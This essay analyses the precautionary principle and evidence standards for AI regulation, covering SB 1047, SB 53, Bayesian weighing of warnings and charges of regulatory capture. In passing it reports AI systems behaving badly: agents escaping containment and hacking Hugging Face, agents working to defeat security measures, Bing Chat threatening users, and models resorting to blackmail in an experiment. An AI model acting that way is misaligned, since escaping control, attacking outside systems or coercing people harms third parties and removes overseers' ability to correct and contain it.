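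The ban most clearly fails the condition that people care little about the gains they forgo. Someone with an untreatable cancer does care about a technology that might cure it. In Jones's model, the prospect of halving death rates raised the acceptable one-off risk of extinction from about 2% to 25%. A defender of Gardiner could answer that extinction is so bad that no gain can outweigh it. That is a coherent moral position, but holding it means abandoning the condition that made maximin look reasonable, which was that caution would mean giving up little.

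Maximin also gives an unexpected answer if a ban might not work. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a dying lake that a chemical treatment may or may not save. The treatment does some damage of its own, which counts as a loss of 5, while the death of the lake counts as a loss of 12. The same numbers can describe an AI catastrophe and a ban that some secret developer might evade:

| Choice | The ban would prevent a catastrophe | AI is safe anyway | A catastrophe happens despite the ban |
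|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| No ban | −12 | 0 | −12 |

The worst outcome is to pay for the ban and suffer the catastrophe anyway, so maximin recommends no ban. Minimax regret, another cautious rule, compares each choice with the best alternative in the same situation and minimizes the largest possible shortfall. The ban could fall short by at most 5 and no ban by as much as 7, so this rule recommends the ban. Neither rule uses probabilities. If the catastrophe were extinction, the wasted cost of the ban would hardly matter by comparison, but it would still count against the ban under maximin.

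### Steel and consistency

The philosopher Daniel Steel responded to the charge of paralysis by making consistency a requirement. In his 2014 version of the principle, a person chooses a harm condition, a knowledge condition and a precaution, and the same conditions must not also recommend against that precaution. A second requirement, efficiency, selects the least costly of the precautions that pass this test. Steel calls the two requirements together "proportionality", which differs from the Commission's test of the same name.

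Suppose the harm condition is human extinction and the knowledge condition is that someone can imagine how it might happen. Advanced AI meets both, so the principle recommends a ban. But someone can also imagine a ban leading to extinction, perhaps because humanity then lacks the tools to stop an engineered pandemic. The principle therefore also recommends against the ban, which makes this version inconsistent. Steel raises the knowledge condition just far enough to remove the conflict. The new condition might require, for example, a mechanism that experiments partly support. If the danger from AI meets that condition and the danger from a ban does not, the principle recommends the ban without also recommending against it.

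The answer changes if the harm condition is a million deaths. About 60 million people die each year worldwide. If advanced AI would eventually prevent one death in 50, delaying it by a year would result in about 1.2 million more deaths. A ban would then itself meet the harm condition, and the recommendation would again be inconsistent if the evidence of AI's medical benefits were as good as the evidence of its dangers.

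Steel's efficiency requirement rules out even a consistent ban if a less burdensome consistent measure, such as mandatory testing with restricted release, would meet the same safety target. A supporter of a ban therefore needs evidence that milder measures would fail, as well as evidence of danger.

Steel's reply to Sunstein is the most useful one for a government because it applies the same evidentiary threshold to the dangers of a technology and to the dangers of restricting it. Its weakness is that the results depend heavily on which harm condition is chosen. Choosing extinction excludes deaths caused by delay from the consistency test, and no evidence about AI can show whether that choice is right.

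### The ruin argument

*The Precautionary Principle* (Taleb, Read and colleagues, 2014) argues for applying the principle only to ruin, meaning harm that is irreversible and spreads through a whole system. A gambler can recover from losing half their money but not from losing all of it, because they have nothing left to bet. For this reason, the paper rejects ordinary cost-benefit analysis in cases of potential ruin and requires anyone who proposes to take such a risk to show with near-certainty that it is safe.

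They also argue that small risks of ruin add up. If an activity has a probability p of causing ruin each time, the probability of ruin after n repetitions is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A 0.1% risk seems tolerable once, but after 1,000 repetitions the probability of ruin is 63%, and it approaches certainty as repetitions continue.

This is the strongest of the three arguments for a ban on advanced AI. Extinction caused by a loss of control would be ruin, whereas the population could recover from deaths caused by delayed medicines, however many there were. Only the danger from AI would trigger the principle, so Sunstein's conflict disappears.

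If a ban on frontier AI could itself end in ruin, the stakes are enormous on both sides and, as with Pascal's mugging, cannot settle the choice. Someone still has to compare the probabilities. The argument that a small risk, repeated often enough, ends in ruin also assumes that the risk does not shrink. If the first frontier model carried a 0.1% risk and safety research halved the risk with each new model, the total risk would never exceed 0.2%. The case for a ban would then depend on evidence about whether safety is improving faster than capabilities.

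Taleb and colleagues used their argument to call for severe limits on genetically modified crops, but did not apply it to nuclear power because they considered its accidents more local. Farmers have grown modified crops on a huge scale since the 1990s without ruin. This is some evidence against a high annual risk, but it cannot rule out a small one. Since years of safe use can barely weaken an argument based on a small risk, such an argument needs to pass a demanding test of plausibility at the start.

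### What earlier precautions cost

For a 2013 European Environment Agency report, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner reviewed 88 cases that critics of precaution had described as false alarms. They counted a case as a false alarm only if the authorities had acted on a suspected danger and later evidence had shown that the action was unnecessary. Only four cases qualified: the American swine flu campaign of 1976, restrictions on the sweetener saccharin, restrictions on irradiated food, and the response to southern corn leaf blight, a maize disease. Most of the others involved a real danger, an unsettled scientific question, or an alarm that no regulator had acted on.

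The review is good evidence that critics had exaggerated their list. It does not show that only 4 in 88 precautions are false alarms, because the 88 cases were a collection of complaints, not a sample of regulations. The list would omit an unnecessary rule that nobody complained about, or a useful product that a company abandoned because it expected regulators to refuse it. An unsettled case may also turn out to be a false alarm. The count also does not measure how much harm each mistake did. In the swine flu campaign, the US government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a pandemic that never arrived, and some of them developed a paralysing nerve disorder.

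*Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) estimates the deaths caused by one precaution, Japan's shutdown of its nuclear reactors after the Fukushima accident of 2011. Japan burned more imported fossil fuel instead, and electricity prices rose by as much as 38% in some regions and much less in others, depending partly on how heavily each had relied on nuclear power. The researchers used these differences to estimate how higher prices affected electricity use and, in turn, the number of deaths in cold weather. They found that the price increases caused at least 1,280 deaths between 2011 and 2014 in 21 cities with 28% of Japan's population. They put the deaths from the evacuation after the accident at 1,232.

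The study supports Sunstein's claim that a precaution can cause deaths that nobody notices, since a death in a cold flat looks like any other winter death. It may understate the harm, because it leaves out most of the country and any deaths from dirtier air. But comparing the shutdown's deaths with those from the accident cannot show that the shutdown was a mistake, because its purpose was to prevent another accident. Its deaths should be compared with the number a further accident would have caused, multiplied by the probability of that accident. The study does not estimate this figure. Japan might also have avoided some of the deaths, without reopening the reactors, by subsidising winter heating.

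Both pieces of evidence are of limited use in judging a ban on advanced AI. The Japanese reactors were already supplying electricity, so economists could observe what happened when it became more expensive. The medicines that future AI systems might discover do not exist yet, so estimates of the lives they would save are forecasts, like estimates of an AI catastrophe.

### The principle in recent writing on AI

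*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that international law already obliges states to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. It treats the precautionary principle as a general principle of international law, which would extend the principle beyond the environment, and combines it with the right to life in human rights law, which requires states to take active steps to protect people. The paper concludes that because the possible harm is so large, states cannot use scientific uncertainty as an excuse for failing to regulate.

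Druzin and colleagues accept that scientists disagree about the probability of extinction, and rely on what they describe as general agreement that it is above zero. This is almost the lowest standard of evidence possible, and the probability that a ban would end in catastrophe is also above zero. The argument is more persuasive for the modest duty they defend, which is to regulate, because a state could meet that duty with testing or disclosure rules. The argument's legal basis is also open to dispute. The European Commission called the precautionary principle a general principle of international law in 2000, but Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still disagree about its exact content.

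Others reject the principle for AI outright. Castro and McLaughlin (2019), in *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, argue that most innovations bring large benefits and little risk, so governments should encourage them and deal with problems as they arise. This is a reasonable starting point for a new spam filter, but it is weaker for a technology that might cause a catastrophe nobody could reverse. Sunstein's later paper cites a warning by the economist John Maynard Keynes that people facing an unknowable future tend to assume it will resemble the past. Sunstein notes that someone who reasons this way might expect AI to be safe because earlier technologies did not cause horrific harm.

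Sunstein's position on AI lies between these two. He argues that eliminating every worst case would sacrifice extraordinary gains in health, safety and income, and that a society that spent heavily against each catastrophe it could not quantify might have nothing left for dangers it knew were likely. Yet he considers strong protective measures reasonable when a catastrophe is possible, its probability is unknown and it would be imprudent to wait and learn more. His examples include AI, pandemics and climate change. In the same paper, he finds the case for maximin strongest when the cautious option does not sacrifice very large benefits, so testing and safeguards are easier to defend on these grounds than a ban.

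## The demand for strong evidence before regulation

The dispute over how much evidence should come before AI regulation took its present form in California in September 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a safety bill, SB 1047, partly for lack of evidence, and 17 researchers published a statement calling for a high standard of evidence before any far-reaching law. Their critics replied that a government that waits for evidence may never get it.

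### The veto of SB 1047

According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), SB 1047 would have required developers of very large AI models to submit safety plans to the state attorney general and keep the ability to switch off models under their control. The attorney general could have held them liable if such a model caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The bill would also have required safety testing and a yearly outside audit (Moses, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026).

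Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, wrote that a California law "must be based on empirical evidence and science", but also that the state could not "afford to wait for a major catastrophe". Much of the message concerned an objection that stronger evidence of danger would not have answered. The bill selected models by their cost and the computing power used to train them, and Newsom objected that this would impose strict standards on harmless uses of large models and miss smaller models that might be just as dangerous.

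Other opponents cited the lack of evidence more directly. In a letter that Hadfield-Menell quotes, Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress from California told Newsom there was "little scientific evidence of harm" of the kind the bill was supposed to prevent, such as mass casualties. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, denied that it lacked empirical support and pointed out that AI companies themselves acknowledged the risks.

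Five days before the veto, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* that "highly committal" policy must meet "a high evidentiary standard". They feared that a major law passed without a clear understanding of the risks could do more harm than good. They still wanted more research, more openness from developers and an early-warning system for dangerous models. On openness, however, they mostly listed questions for further study, such as which models a rule should cover.

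The statement does not define "highly committal" or "high". Even a low probability of danger can justify a large commitment. In the earlier example, the threshold for the $10 billion delay was only 2%. A demanding standard can still make sense if it requires good reasons to believe the probability is 2%, rather than proof that the danger is more likely than not.

### Marginal risk as the test

Bommasani and colleagues recommended that researchers study marginal risk, the risk AI adds beyond that of existing tools such as search engines. Suppose 20 in every 1,000 fraud attempts succeed with existing tools and 25 succeed with a model's help. The marginal risk is 5 in 1,000. A regulator who blamed the model for all 25 would think a rule on models could prevent five times as much fraud as it really could.

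Marginal risk also affects the choice of remedy. If most of the danger exists without AI, a government may do better to protect the target. Repairing insecure software, for example, stops attackers whether or not they use a model.

Some people want to allow new regulation only once marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what already existed, is understood. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, has argued for departing from existing rules only "once we understand the marginal risks". This is a much stricter condition than requiring regulators to subtract the risk that already existed. Researchers can estimate the marginal risk of an existing model, for instance with uplift studies, which compare people who have the model with people who do not. They have to forecast the marginal risk of future models, so Casado's condition would rule out most early action.

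The marginal risk also depends on which existing tools a model is compared with. Suppose the first of ten models raises the success rate of the fraud by 5 in 1,000 over a search engine, and each later model raises it by another 5 in 1,000. The tenth then adds 50 in 1,000 compared with a search engine, but a developer who always used the latest available model as the baseline could release all ten without ever reporting a large marginal risk. Bommasani and colleagues give search engines as an example of a baseline, and using them avoids this problem if regulators don't later switch to a newer tool.

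### Why the available evidence may be biased

Hadfield-Menell, Stephen Casper and David Krueger replied to the statement in 2025. Their first premise is that the evidence reaching governments is a biased sample.

Companies choose what to disclose. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, a search assistant that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the faults but never published a report explaining what caused them. Companies also have a legal reason to keep quiet, since lawyers commonly advise them that an engineer's written warning about a design can help the other side in a lawsuit.

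Researchers also tend to study what they can measure. They can easily test whether a model makes openly prejudiced statements, and developers have trained models not to. Subtler prejudice in how models describe people is harder to detect, and it persisted after this training.

Dangers without precedent have no record. The space shuttle *Challenger* completed nine missions before it broke apart in 1986, and those successes encouraged engineers to discount warnings.

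Finally, the companies facing regulation pay for much of the research. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2023. Hadfield-Menell and co-authors add that five of the 17 signatories of the 2024 statement, including a vice-president at Meta, had company ties that the statement did not disclose. This is a fair criticism of the disclosure, but it does not show that the statement's argument is wrong.

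These biases matter most when someone treats a lack of evidence as a sign of safety. How much a lack of evidence should reassure a government depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing no evidence if the danger is real divided by the probability of seeing none if it is not. Suppose a government puts the probability of a danger at 10%, and a harmless technology would never produce a warning sign. If companies disclose enough that a real danger would come to light nine times in ten, the absence of warning signs lowers the probability to about 1%. If they disclose so little that it would come to light only twice in ten, the probability falls only to about 8%.

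The premise therefore supports giving reassurances less weight, but it is not evidence of danger. Some biases also exaggerate the danger. A researcher who looks for alarming behaviour in a model is more likely to publish after finding it than after finding nothing.

### The tobacco and fossil-fuel precedents

The second premise is historical. Strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer appeared in the 1950s. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, tobacco companies' own research confirmed the harm, but they stressed uncertainty in public and supported organisations that would call for more studies. American cigarette packets carried no compulsory warning until 1966, and the first one said only that smoking "may be hazardous".

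Energy companies behaved similarly. A 1968 report commissioned by the American Petroleum Institute linked rising carbon dioxide to higher temperatures and melting ice caps. Exxon's researchers later predicted global warming quite accurately, while the company publicly called such projections speculative.

Hadfield-Menell and co-authors suggest that AI policy is repeating this history by printing three quotations with the subject removed and inviting readers to guess the source of each. The quotations come from a doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress about tobacco, a 1990 paper against climate action, and Lofgren's letter about SB 1047. They do sound alike, but so does anyone who asks for more evidence, including people who turn out to be right. A scientist who wanted better data before the needless restrictions on saccharin would have used the same words.

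Comparing AI to tobacco and fossil fuels presupposes that the danger is real, which is the point in dispute. People remember those cases as scandals because the harm turned out to be enormous and the companies had known about it. The California report uses both cases but states that it does not assume AI companies have the same motives.

The cases better support a narrower conclusion, that AI companies should have to disclose their internal research. Outsiders could not see the companies' research in either dispute, and a duty to publish it would have shortened both. This is a reason for disclosure whether AI proves dangerous or safe, since published results can also end a false alarm.

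### What businesses tell regulators

Critics of the AI industry also fear that companies will use their technical knowledge to overwhelm regulators with information. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for signs of this in 2,664 public comments on 40 AI-related proposed rules and requests for information from US federal agencies. They used language models to extract the sources each comment cited.

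In comments of equal length, universities, government bodies, civil-society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses, which relied mainly on websites. About half of the business comments cited the company's own work, a share not reliably different from that of other groups. More than half of all self-citations came from 38 organisations in several sectors. Preprints, papers that have not yet passed peer review, made up 42% of the research citations.

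Tran and colleagues see a conflict between the industry's calls for evidence-based policy and how little evidence businesses submit, and they suggest the calls may be a delaying tactic. They cannot establish this from their data, because they did not check whether the businesses that cited little were the ones calling for evidence, or whether the citations supported the claims made. Trade associations cited legal and government sources more than twice as often as businesses did, so some companies may leave it to the associations that represent them to cite sources.

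The study is good evidence against the idea that businesses overwhelm regulators with citations in public comments. It provides no evidence on the more important charge that businesses hold back what they know, because test results that a company withholds don't appear in its comments.

### Process rules and substantive rules

Hadfield-Menell and co-authors conclude from these premises that rules designed to produce evidence should need less evidence to justify them. They distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how developers do it. A ban on a food ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They argue that poor scientific understanding can be a legitimate, though not necessarily decisive, reason to postpone a substantive rule, but that it is a reason to adopt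 a process rule.

They list 15 objectives for such rules, including registers of frontier models, risk assessments by companies and independent parties, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully met nine of them and the United States one.

The conclusion fits the earlier finding that information is worth paying for when it could change a decision. Suppose a reporting rule costs $50 million and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading the government to a decision worth $100 billion more. The expected benefit is $100 million, twice the cost. If officials lack the staff to read the reports and the chance falls to 1 in 10,000, the expected benefit is only $10 million, and the rule is no longer worth its cost. Process rules can therefore be justified with less evidence of danger, but only if someone can use the information they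 produce.

Hadfield-Menell and co-authors say less about cost. They call the burden of registering a model practically negligible and note that leading developers have already promised to carry out risk assessments, the most demanding item on the list, but they give no figures. Existing promises also provide little evidence about the cost to a smaller company that has made none, or the cost of delaying a release while an outside assessor finishes work. The argument is convincing for registration and incident reports, but it needs cost figures to support compulsory independent assessments.

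A rule can also belong to both categories. Mowshowitz, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, argues that the bill mostly required developers to have a safety policy, disclose it and follow it. The first two duties concern process. But if a developer's policy promises not to release a model with certain dangerous abilities, the duty to follow it could act as a ban on releasing such a model. This may be why supporters could see the bill as modest while opponents saw it as a major commitment.

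Opponents also worry that process rules will lead to stricter ones. Hadfield-Menell and co-authors reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers, and that evidence is meant to do so. That is a good answer when the information is accurate, but it is less reassuring if officials overreact to a frightening, unrepresentative report and pass a law that is hard to repeal.

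### How far the two sides converged

By July 2025 all 17 signatories of the 2024 statement had endorsed a more detailed programme, together with three further experts. They accepted that industries had sometimes used demands for evidence to justify inaction, and cited tobacco and fossil fuels. They also made four proposals that closely match items on the list of 15:

- Governments should encourage developers to test models before release, with help from outsiders, and to reveal the conditions of the tests, such as whether the developer paid the testers.
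- Large AI companies should have to disclose more about their safety practices, to the public as well as to governments.
- Governments should monitor the harm that models do after release.
- The law should protect outside researchers who test models in good faith. Such researchers often have to get round a model's safeguards to see whether they work, which can breach the developer's terms of service and lead to a ban or a lawsuit.

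The California report, which Newsom had requested at the time of the veto, took a similar position in June 2025. It counts modelling, simulations and historical comparisons as evidence alongside harms that have already occurred, on the grounds that people can predict what a nuclear weapon would do without watching one explode. This greatly weakens the objection in Lofgren's letter. However, several people worked on both documents, so their agreement shows only that one influential group had changed its position.

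Both documents still make marginal risk central. Neither they nor Hadfield-Menell and co-authors specify how strong the evidence should be for a substantive rule. The sides still disagree about whether the law should compel independent testing or just encourage it, and how much to trust evidence that developers produce about themselves.

### How medicine grades evidence

Anyone who demands strong evidence needs a way to tell it from weak evidence. Many medical organisations use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). A panel rates the certainty of the evidence about each outcome of a treatment, such as deaths or strokes, as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials, which assign patients to treatments by chance, starts at high, while observational evidence usually starts at low.

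The panel can then lower the rating if the studies have design flaws, conflict with one another, include too few patients, or test people unlike those the guideline is for, or if researchers seem to have left unfavourable results unpublished. It can raise the rating of observational evidence if the effect is very large or if greater exposure goes with greater harm. The evidence linking smoking to lung cancer comes from observational studies rather than long-term randomised trials, but it meets both of these conditions.

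The panel decides what to recommend in a separate step, where it also considers benefits, harms, costs and what patients value. Weak evidence usually leads to a weak recommendation, but GRADE allows a strong one in some cases, including when a patient's life is in danger or a treatment might cause catastrophic harm.

An equivalent for AI would need agreed starting ratings for forecasts, staged demonstrations, capability tests and incidents. It would also need a public register of tests, like medicine's registers of clinical trials, so that a panel could see which results a company had not published. The panel's members should have no stake in the outcome. Their ratings would need expiry dates because AI models, unlike drugs, don't stay the same for decades, and a test of last year's model may show little about this year's.

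Such a system would work best for questions that researchers can study repeatedly, such as whether a model helps novices with a laboratory task. It would probably rate the evidence on a permanent loss of control as very low, since nobody can run trials of an event that has never happened. Keeping the rating separate from the recommendation would prevent a government from treating a low rating as an automatic reason to do nothing.

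### SB 53 and the laws that followed

Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. The law requires frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents, and it protects some whistleblowers. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, present it as a model for "evidence-generating transparency measures". New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws.

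Some groups that usually resist regulation have approved of limited AI rules. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* judges that law a better first step than SB 1047, and *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative American Enterprise Institute, calls compulsory transparency "the right starting point". The federal government has nevertheless opposed state laws on frontier AI, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

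SB 53 does not require outside audits. A California Assembly committee had proposed annual audits from 2030, to give the new auditing industry time to grow, but the final law left them out. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that lobbying by technology companies had weakened the bill. The lobbying casts some doubt on the claim that process rules cost developers little, although companies may have worried more about what audits would reveal than about paying for them. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that without audits, the state has no systematic way to verify that developers comply. It has to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

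The law also missed an incident it might have been expected to record. In 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their containment environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. State officials said the event did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Near misses are among the few real-world warnings available before a catastrophe, so a law meant to produce evidence loses much of its purpose if its reporting threshold excludes them. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, defends SB 53 as a response to the evidence dilemma but wants California to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

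Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* that OpenAI asked California in August 2026 to expand the law's safeguards. This fits poorly with a simple version of the tobacco comparison, though a company can support one rule and lobby against another.

In September 2026 Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing. According to Moses, one creates a voluntary scheme for state-approved auditors, the other creates a register of auditors from 2029, and neither requires developers to undergo an audit. Later that month, Newsom ordered officials to draft recommendations on compulsory independent verification, auditors inside AI companies, wider incident reporting and a "kill switch" for frontier models. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cites apparent attempts to make biological weapons with AI products, and agents that worked to defeat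 companies' security measures. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, noted that the order revived parts of the bill Newsom had vetoed. Alondra Nelson, who signed the 2024 statement, is one of the four advisers on the recommendations.

Supporters of the veto can argue that waiting worked, because the governor began to consider stricter measures once there was evidence. Wiener thinks Newsom should have signed the original bill, which would have put audits and a shutdown requirement into law before the agents escaped. Settling this disagreement requires knowing how well those measures work, and the incident does not show whether they would have prevented the escape or limited the damage.

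## Weighing a warning from a source with something to gain

OpenAI's request for a stricter law in California may have come from worry, commercial calculation or both. Officials who receive such a warning cannot be sure of the company's motives, but they can ask how likely it would have been to give the same warning if there were no danger. The more likely that is, the less the warning should change their view.

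### Bayes' rule and the likelihood ratio

Bayes' rule sets how far a piece of evidence should change a belief. It is easiest to use with odds, which compare the probability that something is true with the probability that it is not. A 2% probability of danger, for example, means odds of 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. The rule combines these odds with the likelihood ratio introduced earlier:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

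Suppose a danger has a 2% chance of being real, and an expert would warn of it 90% of the time if it is real and 30% of the time if it is not. The expert's warning has a likelihood ratio of 3, so it raises the odds from 1:49 to 3:49, a probability of about 6%. A company that gains from fear might also warn 90% of the time if the danger is real, but 85% of the time if it is not. Its warning has a likelihood ratio of only 1.06, so the probability stays near 2%.

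This difference can determine whether a policy is justified. In the earlier example, when the government was unsure whether its $10 billion delay would work, the threshold for the delay was 4%. The expert's warning would justify the delay, but the company's would not.

The company's motive makes its warning weaker evidence of danger, but doesn't make it evidence of safety. The warning would be evidence of safety only if the company were more likely to give it when there was no danger than when there was. Showing that the company profits from fear therefore gives people a reason to stay near their initial 2% estimate, but not to go below it.

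The same arithmetic covers sources that stay quiet, and sources with a motive to deny danger:

| Source | Warns if the danger is real | Warns if it is not | Probability after a warning | Probability after no warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert with nothing to gain | 90% | 30% | 5.8% | 0.3% |
| Company that gains from fear | 90% | 85% | 2.1% | 1.3% |
| Investor who loses from fear | 20% | 10% | 3.9% | 1.8% |

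The investor's reassurance is worth almost as little as the company's warning. But if the investor did warn, the probability would nearly double.

All these percentages are invented. Nobody has measured how often AI companies would warn of a danger that did not exist, so most of the dispute about their motives is indirectly about that number.

### Reports that leave out the number of attempts

A source can also mislead without saying anything false, by choosing what to report. Suppose a harmless AI system behaves alarmingly in 1% of trials. If researchers run 200 independent trials, the probability of seeing no alarming behavior is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%, so they will see at least one alarming episode about 87% of the time.

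Suppose also that a dangerous system behaves alarmingly in 10% of trials. If researchers run a single trial and the system behaves alarmingly, the likelihood ratio is 10, which raises a 2% probability of danger to 17%. If they run 200 trials and report only that an alarming episode occurred, the likelihood ratio is about 1.15 and the probability rises to 2.3%. A newspaper reader who hears about one episode but not the number of trials cannot tell which figure to use. Critics have raised this problem about an experiment in which AI models resorted to blackmail.

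Publishing both the number of alarming episodes and the total number of trials solves most of the problem of selective reporting. In 200 trials, a dangerous system might produce about 20 alarming episodes and a harmless one about 2, and few people would confuse the two. A low rate can still matter if customers run a system millions of times a day, but readers need to know the rate to judge that too.

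### Silence, and statements that cost something

Economists have studied when people should trust an interested party that chooses what to disclose. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) analysed a salesman who can withhold any of his data about a product but cannot misreport it, and a buyer who can tell when something is missing. Milgrom proved that the buyer will assume the worst about whatever is withheld, so the salesman does best to disclose everything that matters to the buyer.

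Suppose ten companies run safety tests and each gets a different score from 1 to 10, where higher is safer. If all of them stay silent, customers assume an average score of 5.5, so the companies with 6 or more gain by publishing. Customers then assume that the silent companies average 3, so the companies with 4 and 5 publish too. The company with 3 follows, then the company with 2, until only the company with 1 is silent and customers can infer its score from its silence.

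This reasoning fails if customers don't know whether a company has a score, because a company with a bad result can then pass for one that never ran the test. Outsiders often don't know whether an AI company has run a given test. If companies had to enter each test in a public register before running it, outsiders could learn something from a company's silence about the result, even if the law let the company keep it private.

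Milgrom also considered a buyer who has time for only a few pieces of data. The salesman presents the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those. A government that reads a short summary of a long series of tests should likewise assume that the omitted results are less reassuring than those in the summary if its author wants to reassure, and less alarming if its author wants to alarm.

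A statement deserves more weight when it goes against the speaker's interests, because fewer people would make it without believing it. Most people would not resign and give up valuable shares to make a criticism of their employer that they did not believe. Similarly, an AI company gains much less from disclosing that its own agents broke into another company's systems than from declaring that AI in general is dangerous, so the disclosure deserves more weight.

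A sacrifice shows that a person is sincere, but sincere people can be wrong. Suppose employees come to believe in a danger 60% of the time when it is real and 40% of the time when it is not. Then even perfect proof that an employee believes in the danger has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5, which raises the probability that the danger is real from 2% to 3%. To raise it further, the employee has to show other people the evidence behind the belief.

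### The charge that AI companies exaggerate

In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, shared an essay about being "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's chief AI adviser, replied that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Sacks also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups, according to Lee (2025), in *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*.

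Regulatory capture means bending regulation to serve the companies it is supposed to control. In August 2026, David Sacks again accused Anthropic of it (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*). The charge is that Anthropic uses fear to obtain strict rules that it can follow more easily than start-ups and developers of open models can.

If the charge is right, Anthropic should favour rules that burden smaller rivals more than itself. Amodei answered that the company tries to do the opposite, and that many of the rules it has supported exempt companies with low revenue or small training budgets, or apply only to the most advanced models. Anyone can check this by reading the bills, so it is better evidence than a declaration of good intentions. But his reply does not fully answer Sacks, because a rule that spares a small company now may burden it once it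 has grown enough to compete with Anthropic.

A rule can favour large companies and still be worth having. Kahn grants that restaurant chains probably find safety rules easier to follow than small restaurants do, but notes that San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants. Whether an AI rule is justified depends on the danger as well as on who gains from the rule.

Other critics think companies use warnings of danger to sell their products. Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that customers will trust a technology that could end civilisation to handle their email. Serazio, who studies media, accepts that the risk may be real even if the warning works as advertising. Mulgan (2026), in *The AI distraction machine*, points out that technology leaders also have to stress AI's power in order to raise capital from investors.

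These motives better explain why companies call AI powerful than why they call it hard to control. Business customers want an assistant that can do difficult work but not one that might attack another business, so a company that cared only about sales would advertise both power and obedience. The investor Gavin Baker has complained that Amodei's warnings turn the public against AI, and he fears this is making business harder for AI companies.

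A third version of the charge fits the companies' behaviour better. Doctorow (2026) argues in *AI's big beasts aren't really scared of their products* that the large American AI companies want to stop fighting each other and to gain protection from China. A slowdown that bound every company would spare each some of the cost of the race. Support for a collective slowdown is therefore weaker evidence of sincerity than a unilateral delay, such as the six-week delay Anthropic announced in November 2026.

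### Scott Alexander's reply

The blogger Scott Alexander (2026) rejects all of these stories in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. He argues that experts outside the companies share the worry, that company leaders expressed it before they had companies, and that such a plot would be very stupid.

Alexander cites two sets of outside experts: the AI researchers in a survey, most of them academics, and two of the three scientists often called the godfathers of AI. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about the technology, and Yoshua Bengio began campaigning the same year. The third, Yann LeCun, is not worried and runs an AI company worth $3 billion. Some former employees of AI companies have also risked money to speak. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to disparage it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares.

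Some experts who warn about AI do not stand to gain from doing so, which is a strong answer to the claim that profit explains the warnings. How much these experts add to the evidence of danger is harder to say, because it depends on how independently they reached their views. Suppose an expert is three times as likely to give a warning if the danger is real as if it is not. Two independent warnings would then raise a 2% probability of danger to about 16%, but if the second expert only repeats the first, the probability rises to only about 6%. AI researchers read the same papers and work with the same people, so the right figure is probably somewhere in between.

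In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball argues that the industry has spent years teaching the public to see AI as the dangerous creation of geniuses, and now seems to believe it. If so, its employees' sincerity is weak evidence of danger, and so is their agreement, since they have all absorbed the same story. But Ball also mentions that the philosopher Nick Bostrom published a book about the danger in 2014, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Today's leading companies therefore did not start the story, though they may have spread it.

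Alexander's second argument is that Amodei cannot have adopted his views on AI safety to protect a company he had not yet founded. In October 2013, when Amodei did not work in technology, he took part in a long debate about how to respond to the risk that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity. In 2017, as an employee of OpenAI, he told an interviewer that he hoped to make AI organisations cooperate on safety instead of racing.

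However, someone who was already convinced in 2013 might have kept warning no matter what later AI systems were like. Long-held conviction, like a profit motive, raises the chance that a person will warn when there is no danger. The 2013 debate shows that Amodei did not invent the worry for money, but it also means his general warnings now add little to what he thought then. Specific new findings from Anthropic's models add more, because he could not have had them in 2013.

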